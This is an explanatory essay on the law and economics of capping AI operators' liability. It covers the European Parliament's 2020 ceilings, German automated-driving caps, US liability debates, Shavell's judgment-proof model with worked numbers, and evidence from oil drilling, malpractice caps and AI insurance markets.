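# Liability caps, safety incentives and AI firms that cannot pay: the law and economics

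## What a liability cap is and which caps have been proposed for AI operators

A liability cap is a legal maximum on what an injurer owes for one accident, however great the harm. Lawmakers have long capped the liability of shipowners and nuclear plant operators, and Germany caps the liability of car keepers. For nuclear plants and cars, the cap is part of a bargain in which injured people no longer have to prove that anyone was careless, and the injurer's liability is limited in return. Since 2020, European legislators have discussed the same bargain for artificial intelligence, under which the party running an AI system would have to pay for the harm the system causes without proof of fault, but only up to a fixed maximum.

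Liability compensates people who have been hurt and gives those who might hurt them a financial reason not to. A cap clearly reduces compensation when an accident is large, but its effect on the incentive to avoid harm is less obvious. Economic analysis of that effect starts with Steven Shavell's model of an injurer too poor to pay for the harm it causes.

### Fault, care and activity

A firm that runs delivery robots on city pavements, for example, is the operator because it runs the AI system, controls its risk and benefits from its use. The developer, which may be the same firm, built the robots' software.

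Under strict liability, an operator pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so a cyclist knocked down by its robot would have to show, for instance, that the operator ignored a warning about the brakes. The choice between these rules is a core dispute in the American debate about AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own), according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A second dispute is how to divide responsibility among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task.

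Care means costly effort that makes an accident less likely or less severe. For the robot firm, it might be more testing, a lower top speed, or a person watching the cameras. Efficient care is the level that minimises the cost of care plus expected harm, where expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. This is usually less than the most care possible. The firm should keep hiring camera-watchers until the next one's salary would exceed the harm that person is expected to prevent.

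Activity level means whether and how much a party engages in the risky activity, which here is how many robots the firm sends out and for how many hours. A firm that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to send out fewer robots. Under strict liability, however, each extra robot adds its expected damages to the firm's costs.

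### What a cap is not

Suppose a robot's battery sets fire to a building and causes €50 million of harm. If the firm's liability is capped at €10 million, it owes €10 million, and the victims bear the other €40 million unless someone else pays. Several other arrangements also leave victims without full compensation, and people often confuse them with caps.

An exemption removes the firm's debt entirely. A safe harbour is an exemption with conditions attached. For example, ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as a "carrot" for companies that accept third-party audits and disclose how they work. A firm that kept to those terms would owe nothing for the fire, but one that broke them would owe the full €50 million. A cap normally applies to careful and careless operators alike, although a legislature can withdraw it from an operator who was at fault.

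A policy limit is the most an insurer will pay under a contract. If a firm owes €50 million and its policy limit is €10 million, the insurer pays €10 million and the firm still owes €40 million. An insolvent firm also owes the full amount but cannot pay it, so a firm with €10 million in assets pays €10 million and closes. Before the accident, that firm stands to lose the same sum as a firm whose liability is capped at €10 million, which is why Shavell's analysis carries over to caps. After the accident, however, a rich firm with a cap can pay its €10 million and continue operating with the rest of its assets.

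Caps can also apply per victim, per accident or per year, and the amount of a cap means little without knowing which. With a per-victim cap of €2 million, ten people who each suffer €1 million of injury all recover in full, and the operator pays €10 million. If the same €2 million is a per-accident cap, the ten share it and get €200,000 each. A per-year cap covers all accidents in a year, so compensation for an accident in March may leave nothing for people hurt in December.

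### The European Parliament's ceilings of 2020

The most detailed proposal to cap the liability of AI operators is the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution of 20 October 2020 with a complete draft regulation annexed. Members adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. The resolution never had the force of law. Parliament used it to ask the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU legislation, to propose a regulation along these lines.

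The draft would impose strict liability on operators of "high-risk" systems, meaning autonomous ones with a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected", which an annex would list. Only force majeure would excuse these operators. They could not avoid liability by showing due diligence or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. "Operator" covers both the party that uses the system and benefits from it (the frontend operator) and a party that continuously shapes the technology and supplies data and backend support (the backend operator), unless product liability law already covers the latter. Operators of AI outside the list would be liable only for fault, though they would have to prove that they were not at fault, and national law would set the amounts, so the European ceilings would apply only to the systems Parliament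 considered high-risk.

Those ceilings are €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. The second ceiling also covers "significant immaterial harm", meaning serious harm to personal interests that causes a verifiable economic loss. Operators would have to carry enough liability insurance to cover these sums, and they could not use contracts with potential victims to avoid the rules. Victims would keep any separate claims under contract or product liability law, so the ceilings would limit only what an operator owes under this regulation.

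It is unclear whether the €2 million cap applies per victim or per accident. The first paragraph of Article 5 sets the sum for harm to "an affected person", which reads like a per-victim cap. The second paragraph makes it a per-accident cap, because if the combined compensation for several victims of the same operation exceeds the "maximum total amounts", each victim's payment shrinks in proportion until the total fits.

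The confusion probably comes from an earlier text. *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (Voss, 2020), dated 4 May 2020, proposed caps of €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property. Axel Voss, the member in charge of the file, made each cap a total for "one or several persons" harmed by the same operation, which fitted the rule on proportional cuts. Parliament then rewrote the first paragraph in the singular but left the second unchanged.

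On the shared reading, Parliament cut Voss's ceiling for injuries to a fifth of what he had proposed. On the per-victim reading, it raised the operator's maximum exposure in any accident with more than five badly injured people. The wording of the second paragraph favours the shared reading. But in a recital, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles, Parliament describes the regulation as concerned with the harm of "a single person resulting from a single operation", which supports the per-victim reading.

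That recital also gives the main reason for keeping the sums low. Product liability law deals with a whole product line that shares one defect, whereas the operator's regulation deals with one operation of one system, so Parliament wanted a "significantly lower ceiling". This reasoning works for a robot that hits a pedestrian but poorly for a single operation that injures many people, which the rule on proportional cuts is plainly meant to cover. The regulation's definitions also omit "operation". If one faulty update sends a hundred robots into traffic on the same morning, a court would have to decide whether that was one operation with one ceiling or a hundred operations, each with its own ceiling.

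Parliament also had reasons related to insurance. Insurers lacked claims data on AI, and Parliament worried that uncertainty would make premiums "prohibitively high" and so hold back research and innovation. It wanted small firms and start-ups to be able to raise capital. It also doubted that the market would design compulsory cover well on its own, because it expected insurers to offer one-size-fits-all policies and operators to choose the cheapest. Voss had been less worried about this and expected insurers to close any gap themselves. In the draft, Voss also argued from tradition that this regime should fix the amount of compensation because national strict liability regimes do.

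For accidents whose damage far exceeds the ceiling, Parliament encouraged member states to set up special compensation funds for a limited time, and it rejected a permanent EU fund paid for with public money. It also affirmed that victims need a right to "full compensation". Under a €2 million ceiling, victims of a serious accident cannot receive that unless a government pays the difference. Parliament observed at the start of its draft that liability motivates people to avoid causing harm, but its reasons for the ceilings do not address how a ceiling affects that motivation.

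### What became law in Europe

The Commission did not take up the plan. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 kept to fault-based claims and tried to make them easier to prove through court orders to disclose evidence and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. It included no strict liability for operators, no compulsory insurance and no cap on liability, and it left the decision on whether to add the first two until a later review. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

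EU product liability law has moved away from caps. The 1985 Product Liability Directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least €70 million. Germany, among others, used this option and set its cap at €85 million. The 2024 directive that replaces it drops the option and treats software, including AI, as a product. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer whose defective AI injures people will face strict liability under EU law with no maximum. The victim must still prove a defect. The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a firm that only runs someone else's AI is mostly outside it.

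Germany already has a cap in force on liability for operating AI on its roads. Under the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for the harm it does, up to €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one event and €1 million for property. When the harm results from a highly or fully automated driving function, or from the operation of an autonomous one, the caps double to €10 million and €2 million, the same figures as in Voss's draft. The caps apply only to claims made without proof of fault, and a victim who can prove negligence under the civil code can recover the full loss. This helps explain the doubling, because when software is driving there may be no careless driver to sue, and the capped claim against the keeper may be the only one the victim can win.

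| Text | Death or injury | Property | What one ceiling covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive of 1985 | €70 million or more | No ceiling | All victims of one defect | Optional for member states; dropped in the 2024 directive |
| German Road Traffic Act, automated driving | €10 million | €2 million | All victims of one event | In force |
| Voss | €10 million | €2 million | All victims of one operation | Draft, May 2020 |
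| European Parliament | €2 million | €1 million, with some immaterial harm | One victim or one operation, depending on the reading | Request to the Commission, October 2020 |

### The United States in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American politicians were arguing about whether AI companies are liable at all and what a plaintiff would have to prove, questions that come before any cap on liability. The Trump administration preferred lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that the makers of AI should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reported his statement that the government would not be a "liability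 shield" for the labs.

Bessent was rejecting an exemption from liability, which is different from a cap. A government could hold every AI company liable and still limit the damages they pay. But if liability is the best guarantee of safety, as Bessent argued, a low enough cap would remove most of that guarantee.

Existing law may not be adequate to decide who is liable when an AI agent goes rogue. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's acts or how careful its maker has to be. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own.

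Members of Congress have drafted fixes. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would expose both operators and developers to civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released as a discussion draft on 7 October, would go further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and Stanciuc described it as holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, which is strict liability.

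Stanciuc gives a standard of fault for both the Hawley–Murphy and Trahan texts but mentions no liability cap. This is weak evidence that neither text has one, because a short news account could easily omit it. Sponsors can also add a cap to a discussion draft at any time.

Outside Congress, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes. Its drafters want developers to bear this liability because such harm could reach "a magnitude no individual victim, deployer, or downstream provider can absorb or insure". The same reasoning counts against capping the liability, because losses above the cap would fall back on the people who, on this account, cannot carry them.

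## How a limit on payment weakens the motive to take care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the utility cannot lose more than its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk and spend too little on safety. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, even though it could pay part of what it owed. Shavell's model explains both mistakes and, with one small change, also covers a liability cap.

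### The model and a worked example

An injurer spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra euro lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, and the injurer has assets y and no insurance.

Efficient care minimises the average cost to society, x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it causes. Under strict liability, an injurer that can pay for all the harm faces the same cost, so it chooses efficient care. An injurer whose assets, y, are less than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y.

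A cap K enters the formula just as assets do. The operator now minimises x + p(x)min(y, K, h), and its exposure, the most an accident can cost it, is the lowest of y, K and h. Capped liability and limited assets are such similar problems that Dari Mattiacci first presented an analysis of insolvent injurers under the title "Maximum Upper Threshold on Liability".

Suppose an AI system could cause an accident with €1,000 million of harm. With no care, the probability of the accident is 10%, and every €1.4 million or so spent on care halves it. The formula is p(x) = 0.1e^(−0.5x), where x is spending on care in millions of euros. This formula is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. The efficient level of care minimises total social cost, which is spending on care plus expected harm. Here it is €7.82 million, which reduces the probability to 0.2% and expected harm to €2 million,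 for a total social cost of €9.82 million.

With a cap of 100, the operator spends only 3.22 on care, because another euro of care would reduce its expected damages by less than a euro. The probability of an accident rises to 2% and the social cost to 23.2. The operator's expected cost of care and damages falls by 4.6, from 9.82 to 5.22, while victims bear an expected uncompensated loss of 18. With a cap of 20 or less, even the first euro of care does not pay for itself, so the operator takes no care and the social cost is 100.

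| Exposure | Care under strict liability | Accident probability | Social cost | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 2% | 23.2 | 3.22 |
| 300 | 5.42 | 0.67% | 12.1 | 5.42 |
| 400 | 5.99 | 0.5% | 11.0 | 7.82 |
| 1,000 | 7.82 | 0.2% | 9.82 | 7.82 |

*The accident probability and social cost are those under strict liability.*

Limiting a firm's exposure does the most harm when the limit is very low. Cutting exposure from 1,000 to 400 adds about 1.2 to the social cost, while cutting it from 100 to 20 adds almost 77. A high cap may therefore do little harm to safety, and the size of the cap matters more than whether there is one. In this example, the European Parliament's €2 million ceiling would be far too low to induce any care if it covered the whole accident, though Parliament had much smaller accidents in mind.

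Insolvency weakens the incentive to take care only for firms too poor to pay in full, whereas a cap also weakens it for firms that could have paid. A start-up with assets of 50 can lose at most 50 whether or not the law caps liability at 100, so it spends 1.83 on care either way. A company with assets of 5,000 would take efficient care without the cap but spends only 3.22 with it.

### Whether to run the system at all

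A cap also affects the activity level, since an operator may run a system that costs society more than it is worth. Suppose that running the system is worth 15 to the operator before it pays for care and accidents. With efficient care, the project costs society 9.82 and yields a net gain of 5.18. With the cap of 100, the operator expects to pay 5.22 and keep 9.78, so it goes ahead even though the project now costs society 23.2 and produces a net loss of 8.2.

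The same cap can lead the operator to choose an AI system over a safer method. Suppose the operator could have people do the job at no risk and make a profit of 9. It would still choose the AI system, which brings it 9.78 under the cap. Without the cap, the AI system would bring it only 5.18, so it would choose the people.

### Why the negligence rule holds up better

Under strict liability, more care makes it less likely that the operator will have to pay, but under negligence an operator that takes the required care pays nothing. Negligence therefore gives it a much stronger reason to raise its care all the way to the required level. Shavell proves in his first proposition that, under negligence, the level of assets at which injurers start to take efficient care is lower than the harm they might cause.

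In the example, an operator that meets the negligence standard spends 7.82 on care and pays no damages. If an operator with an exposure of 400 ignored the standard, its best choice would be to spend 5.99 on care and expect to pay 2 in damages, for a total of 7.99, so it complies. The operator complies whenever its exposure is above about 368, whereas strict liability induces efficient care only at an exposure of 1,000. Below 368, the operator ignores the standard and takes the same care under either rule, which is 3.22 with a cap of 100.

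Negligence is still the weaker rule for discouraging excessive activity, since an operator that complies would run a project worth 9 even though it costs society 9.82. Courts must also know what level of care is efficient and be able to tell whether the operator took it. If they set the standard at 5, an operator has no reason to spend more to satisfy them.

Germany's road traffic law combines the two rules by capping only claims made without proof of fault. Suppose a rich operator owes at most 100 if it took efficient care and the full 1,000 if it did not. Efficient care then costs it 7.82 plus 0.2 in expected damages, or 8.02 in all. Taking less care would cost it at least 9.82, so it takes efficient care despite the cap. Such a cap weakens incentives much less than one that covers every claim, provided victims can prove negligence when software was in control.

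### Costs of care, reputation and uneven harms

Shavell treats care as effort that does not use up the injurer's money. He notes that if care did cost money, the injurer could pay only y − x after an accident, but he considers the effect unimportant. T. Randolph Beard took it more seriously in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). If an accident would bankrupt a firm, it would lose the money it spent on care anyway, so victims in effect pay part of the cost of that care. Beard found that such a firm may even take too much care. The effect matters when accidents are likely. In the example they are rare, and an operator with assets of 100 would spend 3.19 instead of 3.22. Beard's finding gives little reassurance about caps, because a rich operator with a cap of 100 must pay the full 100 however much it has spent on care, and so would still spend 3.22.

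*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses Shavell's ranking when care costs money, concluding that strict liability then produces more care than negligence. The example does not show this reversal. If the operator pays for care out of the same assets it would use to pay damages, the asset level at which it complies with the negligence standard rises only from 368 to about 374. The ranking evidently depends on how one models the negligence rule, so it is less secure than the basic result that low exposure weakens care.

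A more serious objection is that a cap does not stop customers from leaving after an accident. If an accident would cost a rich operator 300 in lost business on top of a capped payment of 100, the operator stands to lose 400 and spends 5.99 on care. For a well-known AI company, the lost business could easily exceed the cap. But the prospect of losing business gives little extra reason for care to a firm that the accident would bankrupt anyway, and customers may care less about harm to strangers, such as a cyclist hit by a delivery robot, than about harm to themselves.

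The model also gives every accident the same size, whereas real harms vary. A cap makes no difference to accidents that fall below it, so its effect depends on how much of the expected harm comes from larger ones. Suppose nine accidents in ten cause harm of 50 and the tenth causes 9,550, so that the average is still 1,000. A cap of 1,000 would have no effect in the original example, but here it cuts the average payment per accident to 145 and care to 3.96. For a given average harm, variation in size can only make a cap more damaging to incentives.

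A cap weakens the motive to take care less when the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents. Better brakes on a delivery robot do both, so an operator that installs them to avoid paying for ordinary collisions may also prevent some of the worst ones. Liability for ordinary accidents gives the operator no reason to take a precaution that helps only in a catastrophe. Under a cap of 100, the operator also saves nothing by installing a shutdown system that would reduce the harm from 1,000 to 500, because it owes 100 either way.

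### Evidence from Texas oil and gas

The clearest evidence that exposure to liability affects care comes from oil and gas producers, many of which are too small to pay for the pollution they might cause. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 Texas law that required all producers to post bonds against environmental costs, either by depositing their own assets or by paying an insurer to guarantee the sum. Most had previously paid a $100 annual fee instead.

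The bonds were small. Boomhower explains in an earlier version of the paper, a chapter of the dissertation *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), that a $25,000 bond covered up to ten wells and a $250,000 bond covered more than a hundred. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but firms with weak finances or poor safety records could pay more than 10 to 15%. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal month depended on when it had first applied. Because that month was close to random, Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

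Many small producers left the industry. According to the article's online appendix, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. Departing firms had been leaving about 16 wells a month unplugged, and that number fell to about three. Unplugged wells can contaminate groundwater. Violations of water protection rules fell by nearly a quarter. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

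*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the fall in violations came from small drillers, while large drillers showed no meaningful change. Shavell's model predicts this, because the large firms already had enough to lose to make care worthwhile.

The results on firms' exit are more secure than those on blowouts, which compare statewide totals before and after the law. The figures also don't measure how much more careful any given firm became. Some of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving, and some from insurers charging risky firms more. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that insurance requirements tend to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful a firm is.

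A cap would have the opposite effect from the Texas law. It would give an AI company with billions in assets the incentives that a small driller had before 2001. Limiting what a firm must pay should weaken the motive to take care in AI as it did in drilling, but the size of the effect may differ, because drillers know how to plug a well and what it costs, whereas AI operators often do not know which precautions would prevent a rare disaster.

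### Moving the hazard to a firm that cannot pay

Full liability gives rich firms a reason to hand dangerous work to poor ones, which counts in favour of caps. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as workplace exposure to carcinogens, where disease appears long after the exposure and a firm has years to move its assets out of claimants' reach. They linked the tougher liability of the 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky sectors. Boomhower points out that this kind of comparison between industries can mistake other differences for the effect of liability. Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which used differences between American states' pollution laws, found that strict liability reduced toxic releases. It also found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number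 had not necessarily grown.

In *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states from 1992 to 2023. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had stayed with the same owner. For wells sold by large firms to small ones, the gap was about 9 points. Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since small firms with lower costs can keep old wells running longer.

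Regulators may make the problem worse by being lenient with firms that might be unable to pay. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) examines Diversified Energy, which owned about 68,000 wells, roughly a quarter of them acquired from major producers. It puts the company's cleanup obligations at $3.3 to $3.8 billion, against revenue of $1.05 billion in 2023. Pennsylvania settled for a promise to plug fifty wells a year. The article suggests that regulators hold back because strict enforcement could bankrupt the company and leave taxpayers with the bill.

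An AI company could likewise leave a risky system to a thinly funded subsidiary or customer if the law held only the operator liable. In the example, a rich operator without a cap expects to pay 9.82 for care and damages. Moving the system to a company with assets of 20 would reduce that cost to 2, a saving of 7.82. Under a cap of 100, the saving would be only 3.22, so the operator would have less reason to move the system. If the cap prevents the move, it reduces the social cost from 100 to 23.2. This is an argument for a cap only where the law cannot hold the parent company or the developer liable.

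### Evidence from caps on malpractice damages

The best-studied liability caps are in American medicine. Many states limit the non-economic damages that a patient can recover for malpractice, which compensate for pain and suffering rather than medical bills and lost earnings. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found higher rates of preventable adverse events in hospitals after states adopted such caps. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with control states, according to the working-paper abstract posted by the consumer group Public Citizen. Injuries rose but deaths did not, according to Relias Media. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) says the best available research found a 16% increase in adverse events.

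In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) found that caps on malpractice damages and related reforms had small and statistically insignificant effects on every measure they studied: deaths among hospital patients with selected conditions, avoidable admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers in childbirth. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. At one end of their range of uncertainty, hospital death rates were only 2% lower without a cap. In a literature review, Courtemanche and co-authors also conclude that most of the evidence shows no harm to patients from these caps.

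The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zabinski and Black counted a wider set of hospital injuries, which could increase without affecting death rates or cancer screening. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that malpractice caps have at most a modest effect on safety.

The malpractice evidence is weak reassurance about AI. Malpractice liability is based on negligence, and the model predicts that a cap on such liability has little or no effect if doctors still face enough exposure to make them meet the standard of care. The caps also do not limit compensation for bills and lost earnings, and doctors usually carry insurance, so they rarely pay the damages themselves. The European Parliament's ceiling would apply to strict liability and to all the harm it covers, and the model predicts a larger loss of care under such a cap.

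Frakes and Jena found a much stronger response when states changed what the law required of doctors. Courts had traditionally judged doctors by local custom, so the law rarely required more than they already did. Quality rose substantially where a switch to national standards required better care, and it did not fall where the switch allowed worse care. AI operators have no long-settled custom for courts to apply, so a clear legal standard of care could change their behaviour more than it changed doctors'.

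## The argument that a ceiling makes AI risk insurable

A cap alone does not make a firm that is too poor to pay for an accident more careful. Supporters of caps therefore want to pair them with compulsory insurance, so that an insurer's money is at stake as well as the firm's.

The argument starts from the claim that insurers will not cover unlimited losses from a technology they understand poorly, at least not at a price firms can afford. Without insurance, liability beyond a firm's assets neither deters the firm nor compensates its victims. With a ceiling, insurers know the most they could lose, which should make them willing to sell cover. On this view, capped liability can be stricter than unlimited liability if lawmakers set the ceiling above the firm's own assets and require the firm to insure up to that amount, because more money is then at stake in an accident than the firm alone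 could have paid.

### Trout's plan for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument as applied to AI. Trout wrote it as an independent researcher and later joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

The plan would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not, for example, a business that used the model. Liability would also be capped, and developers would have to insure against it. Trout accepts that a cap may seem to encourage carelessness but replies that insolvency already limits what firms pay, and that a cap set well above what developers could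 pay themselves, backed by insurance, would improve on that limit.

Trout also supports compulsory insurance because the developers that race ahead are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now for a risk they would otherwise discount.

Trout suggests that the cap need not be much higher than about $200 billion, because beyond that developers would take little more care and would instead reduce their activity. The worked example gives this idea some support, since raising exposure from €500 million to €1,000 million lowers the social cost by just €0.6 million. But Trout offers no estimate to support the $200 billion figure, and the right figure depends on how bad an accident could be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone.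 If AI helped someone start a pandemic of that size, a $200 billion cap would remove 98% of the liability. It would also be good for a higher cap to reduce developers' activity if that activity cost society more than it was worth.

### Why firms that cannot pay do not insure

The plan makes insurance compulsory because the firms that most need it have little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses this person would never have to bear. Shavell proves that injurers who are indifferent to risk buy no cover when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Those who dislike risk buy it only if their assets exceed a critical level. Under negligence, neither group buys cover in his model, because an injurer who takes the required care owes nothing. Uncertainty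 about what a court would decide could change that.

In the worked example (again in millions of euros), a start-up with assets of 100 expects to pay 5.22 for care and damages if it goes uninsured. If an insurer can observe its care and charges a fair premium (one equal to the expected claims), cover for the full harm of 1,000 would raise the start-up's costs to 9.82, with 7.82 for care and 2 for the premium. With a cap of 500, full cover would still raise them to 8.44, so the start-up would turn down both. Fair insurance would cost more than going uninsured under any cap above the start-up's own assets, and a cap at or below that level would put no extra money at stake.

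### What compulsory cover changes

If the law caps liability at 500 and requires the start-up to insure up to the cap, an insurer that observes care will lower the premium as care rises. The start-up then spends 6.44 on care, which reduces the probability of an accident from 2% to 0.4%. The social cost falls from 23.2 to 10.44, and victims' expected uncompensated loss falls from 18 to 2. For this firm, capped liability with insurance gives better results than unlimited liability without it, as supporters of caps argue.

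The result depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's care. Shavell shows that compulsory full cover leads to efficient care if insurers can observe it, and to no care if they cannot, because the premium is then the same however careful the firm is and the insurer pays for the accident. He imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The utility might cut back on safety inspections that would not affect its premium, even though it would have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at risk. If its insurer could not observe care, the start-up would spend nothing on it, and the social cost would be 100.

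A deductible, the part of a loss that the insured firm pays itself, would prevent the worst of this. If the start-up had to pay the first 80 of any loss, it would spend 2.77 on care and the social cost would be 27.8, not much higher than without insurance. A law that requires firms to buy insurance should therefore let insurers leave a large share of the loss to the firm.

| Firm and rule | Care | Accident probability | Social cost |
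|---|---|---|---|
| Assets of 100, no cap, no insurance | 3.22 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Assets of 100, cap and compulsory cover of 500, care observed | 6.44 | 0.4% | 10.44 |
| Assets of 100, cap and compulsory cover of 500, care not observed | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Assets of 100, no cap, compulsory cover of 500, care observed | 6.80 | 0.33% | 10.14 |
| Able to pay 1,000, no cap | 7.82 | 0.2% | 9.82 |
| Able to pay 1,000, cap of 500 | 6.44 | 0.4% | 10.44 |

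For a firm that could pay the full 1,000, the same cap of 500 raises the social cost slightly, from 9.82 to 10.44.

### A policy limit without a cap

Compulsory insurance produces all of the improvement for the poor firm, and lawmakers can require it without capping liability, because a policy limit already bounds the insurer's loss. If the law required the start-up to carry cover of 500 but left its liability unlimited, the start-up would also stand to lose its own assets of 100. It would spend 6.80 on care, and the social cost would be 10.14, slightly lower than with the cap. The rich firm would still take efficient care, so in this example compulsory insurance with a policy limit gives better results than a liability cap for both firms.

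Insurers already sell policies to AI companies on these terms. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks (cited in Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). No statute capped what OpenAI might owe. Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), also describes compulsory insurance by the amount of cover the law would require. It criticises "shallow" requirements, giving a policy limit of about $100 million as an example.

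Trout (2024) argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a liability cap. But a premium depends mainly on how much the insurer promises to pay, and a policy limit already restricts that amount. A cap does protect the firm's other assets, which may matter to investors. That is a reason to expect more investment in AI, but it doesn't show that insurers need a cap.

### The insurance market in 2026

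Insurers did pull back from AI in 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains that two remove cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI, one from general liability policies and the other from cover for products and completed work. The third applies only to harms such as defamation.

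Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions during the year. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those seeking approval, and that state regulators granted more than 80% of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover for a claim just because the plaintiff alleged that AI played a part.

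A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and not all will use it. AIG said it had no current plans to do so, and Jergler reported in July that it might not be clear how many insurers would exclude AI until policies came up for renewal. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that many existing policies cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect dedicated AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did when it went from very little to a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

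Specialist AI insurers already exist, but Allen found that they covered at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That might be enough for a delivery-robot firm but not for a developer facing claims in the billions.

A cap would address only some of insurers' concerns. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that insurers are reluctant because they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear extremely high costs. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability, and Allen reports that it failed three. A cap would address one of these failures, the maximum possible loss, but not another, which is that insurers know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI.

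A cap on each operator's liability also would not prevent many losses from occurring at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". If a faulty model caused harm through a thousand insured businesses, each with a cap of €10 million, their insurers could still owe €10 billion.

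Exclusive liability does more to address this problem than a cap does. If victims could sue only the developer, the claims would fall on one policy instead of thousands. This is a better reason for Trout's package than the need for a cap, but businesses have less reason to use the model carefully if victims can't sue them.

### Who bears the loss above the ceiling

Someone else bears the losses above a cap, and the operator pays nothing for this. With a cap of 500 and observed care, the operator expects to pay 8.44 for a system that costs society 10.44. The difference of 2 is a subsidy from victims, or from the state if it compensates them.

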